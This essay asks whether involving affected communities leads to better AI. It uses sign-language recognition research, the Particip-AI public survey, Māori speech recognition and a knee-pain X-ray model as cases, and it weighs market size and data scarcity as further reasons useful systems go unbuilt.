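Researchers have put a lot of work into AI that recognises or translates sign languages, and most of them are hearing people who don't sign. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers from 2021 to 2023 on systems that take signing as input. All five reviewers are deaf or hard of hearing, and they chose to form the team this way so that they could discuss bias openly.

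Desai and colleagues found that 64 of the papers were motivated mainly by communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. They don't deny that these barriers matter, but they object that many papers treat deaf people as isolated and in need of rescue, when most already have ways of getting by among hearing people. They also think the field's focus on translation has crowded out other work. Few papers studied sign languages for their own sake, for example by building models that label the handshapes and movements that make up a sign.

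The number 64 is weaker evidence of wrong priorities than it may seem. De Meulder (2025) writes in *Deaf in AI* that deaf organisations have for many years campaigned mainly for access to things like education, health care and the courts. So a hearing researcher who chose to work on communication barriers was at least working on something deaf people had asked for.

The review's findings about data are more damaging. Sixty of the papers dealt with continuous signing, meaning whole sentences instead of single signs, and 41 of these used at least one of three datasets made up entirely of television interpreters. Most interpreters are hearing, and they sign under time pressure while following someone else's speech. Deaf viewers have sometimes struggled to understand the interpreters in these broadcasts. A system trained on them may do well on a test made from the same programmes and then fail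 with a deaf person signing naturally, a problem almost any deaf signer could have warned the researchers about.

But the researchers may have already known this and had little choice. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the broadcasts supplied large labelled datasets to a field that is short of them, and some of the people who made the datasets discussed the problem. Sixteen of the 43 public datasets that the reviewers identified had only deaf or hard-of-hearing contributors, so there were alternatives, though some may have been too small for the purpose or limited to single signs.

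Aashaka Desai also led work on ASL Citizen (2023), which shows how a deaf-led project can help reduce the shortage. It collected 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs in American Sign Language from 52 people, who filmed themselves in everyday surroundings. The videos are intended for a dictionary that lets someone look up a sign by making it in front of a webcam. When tested on people who were not in the training videos, a model identified the right sign 63% of the time and had it among its top ten guesses 91% of the time, so a dictionary that shows ten results would usually include the right one.

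These are good results, but no one trained the same model on an equally large set of videos from interpreters, so it's hard to say how much the choice of contributors added. ASL Citizen also covers only single signs, while translation needs whole sentences. A deaf-led project can still leave people out. Contributors copied a model signer's version of each sign, which made the data tidier but lost some of the ways people sign in practice. The 2024 review criticises ASL Citizen for this, although Desai led both the review and the dataset.

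The field's leadership hasn't changed much. De Meulder notes that SignGPT, a British project announced in January 2025 with £8.45 million in funding, had only hearing academics as principal investigators and planned to include interpreted footage in its data.

Deaf people also disagree about whether they want AI interpreting. One highly educated deaf person told De Meulder that AI might finally free people like them from human interpreters, and so from booking problems and loss of privacy. They added that saying so in public would cause an outcry, because governments might use it as an excuse to stop paying for interpreters. Deaf people who read less well or can't afford good technology would then lose the most. A tool that one deaf person wants could therefore leave deaf people as a whole worse off.

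More detailed questions help with this. In interviews that De Meulder cites, deaf people in Europe said AI could suit short, spontaneous, low-stakes exchanges, but they wanted a human interpreter for longer or important conversations. A developer could work from these answers much more easily than from a general yes or no, and a government could use them to decide which interpreting services to protect.

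### What the public would build

Most surveys about AI ask people to judge systems that already exist. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 US adults to suggest uses for AI, first for AI like the generative systems of the time and then for a much more capable version five to ten years away. Each participant picked the use they thought AI would change most. They described the harm and benefit of building it, then the harm and benefit of never building it, and then said whether it should be built.

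Of the chosen uses, 29.5% concerned personal life, such as planning meals, and 10.8% concerned work. Medicine was the most common field, at 13.9%. When people imagined a more capable AI, the share of their ideas that addressed problems facing society, such as climate change, rose from 0.3% to 8.7%. Mun and colleagues contrast these interests with the AI industry's focus on business.

However, the list is not good evidence that useful ideas go unnoticed. Companies were already working on medical AI, tutoring and translation, and anyone with a chatbot can now get a meal plan. The participants came from the general public, so they were likely to think of things that many people want, which companies are least likely to overlook. Finding ideas that only a few people would have, such as a tool for a rare disability, may require surveying those people.

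The questions about not building were more original. About a third of participants thought that not building their chosen use of AI would limit what people could achieve, often by wasting their time, while 16.6% saw no harm in leaving it unbuilt. Some also saw advantages, and one suggested that without an AI translator, more people would learn the local language.

83% of participants said that developers should build the use they had picked. The harm they expected from not building it predicted this view better than the benefit they expected from building it, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.16, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The difference was clearer, at 0.41 and 0.17, when the analysis also accounted for people's confidence. But people who like AI in general may give the answers most favourable to it throughout, so these results don't show that thinking about the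 harm of not building changed anyone's mind.

The survey is still a useful model for a welfare office. Officials usually ask what could go wrong with a system they have proposed. If they also asked claimants what would go wrong without one, somebody might mention benefits people never receive because they don't know about them.

### Māori speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its large archive of recordings of native speakers, many of them elderly. In 2018 it organised a ten-day campaign to collect recordings from Māori speakers. According to Nvidia, whose tools the broadcaster used, the resulting system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%.

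Accuracy could become a social benefit by making transcription faster. Suppose transcribing an hour of tape takes six hours by hand, and correcting a machine's draft takes two. An archive of 1,000 hours would then take 2,000 hours of work instead of 6,000, and students could search it years earlier.

This is probably the best example of a benefit that came from participation. Māori speakers decided what to build, supplied the data and kept control of it. Few outsiders could have collected so many recordings so quickly, because people gave them to an organisation they trusted. The speakers' role went far beyond consultation. A large technology company that sent them a questionnaire would have learned that they wanted speech recognition, which it could have guessed, and would still have had no recordings.

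Some kind of Māori speech recognition would have arrived without Te Hiku. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, covers Māori along with nearly 100 other languages. Te Hiku's added benefit is therefore what its system does better or did sooner, plus the value people place on controlling recordings of their own language.

### Learning from patients without involving them

In the United States, Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally bad. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists' grades instead miss sources of pain within the knee.

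Pierson and colleagues trained their model to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported. Training it to copy the radiologists' grades would have been more obvious. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, while the model's scores accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same model score. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a cause visible in the X-ray.

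The study measured how well the model explains pain, and didn't test whether patients got better treatment. But doctors use the severity of knee damage to help decide who needs a new knee, so a better measure of that damage could matter a great deal to patients whose pain doctors had attributed to something else.

The patients had no part in designing the model. They had answered questionnaires about their pain for a large research project, and the researchers later thought of using those answers for the model. This counts against the idea that developers have to involve people in the design to find out what they know. Here it was enough to choose well what to predict and to have data in which patients described their own experience.

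It still mattered that someone had asked the patients where it hurt and recorded their answers. The variety of patients mattered too, since the model reduced the gap less when the researchers trained it on a less diverse group. A welfare office could likewise train a model on claimants' own accounts of why a payment was wrong, instead of on investigators' verdicts. But few offices have recorded those accounts, and some claimants would have a reason to lie, which patients in a research study generally don't. The office would also be using people's words for a purpose they hadn't agreed to, which some might resent even if the model worked.

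### Small markets, scarce data and hard problems

Developers can leave a useful system unbuilt for reasons that have little to do with whether they asked anyone, such as too few people being willing to pay for it. Suppose a tool for users of a small sign language would cost €3 million to build and €500,000 a year to run. If 20,000 people each paid €30 a year, the company would bring in €600,000, leaving €100,000 a year after running costs, and it would need 30 years to recover its investment. But if the tool were worth €100 a year to each user, society would gain €1.5 million a year after running costs and recover the investment in two years. The company could interview every user and still sensibly decide not to build the tool, so a grant would help those users more than a consultation workshop would.

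AI may shrink this problem, because it is making software much cheaper to write. If the same tool cost €300,000 to build, the company would get its money back in three years. More of the unbuilt systems might then be ones nobody had thought of, so asking people would become more valuable.

Scarce data better explains the state of sign-language AI, and De Meulder calls it the main bottleneck. But the scarcity is partly related to participation. ASL Citizen and Te Hiku both got their data by working with the people who had it, while researchers without those relationships fell back on television broadcasts. Where data is scarce because people don't trust whoever is collecting it, leaving them out may be part of the cause.

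Of the possible reasons useful AI systems go unbuilt, technical difficulty now explains the least. It was a good reason not to automate production schedules in early 2025, and it may still be a good reason why we lack reliable translation between signed and spoken languages. But as models improve, technical difficulty will prevent fewer useful systems from being built.

| System | Small market? | Scarce data? | Technically hard? | Would asking have helped? |
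|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent for production schedules | No | Probably not | Yes, in early 2025 | A little |
| Sign-language translation | Yes, for each language | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the choice of data and uses |
| Māori speech recognition | Yes | Yes, until speakers recorded it | Less so | Only along with control over the data |
| Pain model for knee X-rays | No | No | No | Perhaps, by suggesting the idea earlier |
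| Benefits finder | No | No, the office has the records | No | Only if the office wanted to build it |

The answers in the table are judgements, and the last row is the strongest counterexample to the view that asking people is enough. A benefits finder, which identifies unpaid benefits, is fairly easy to build and could help thousands of people. But it would cost the welfare office money every time it worked, while a fraud model promises to save money. The office would therefore have a reason to build the fraud model first, even if claimants asked for a benefits finder at every meeting.
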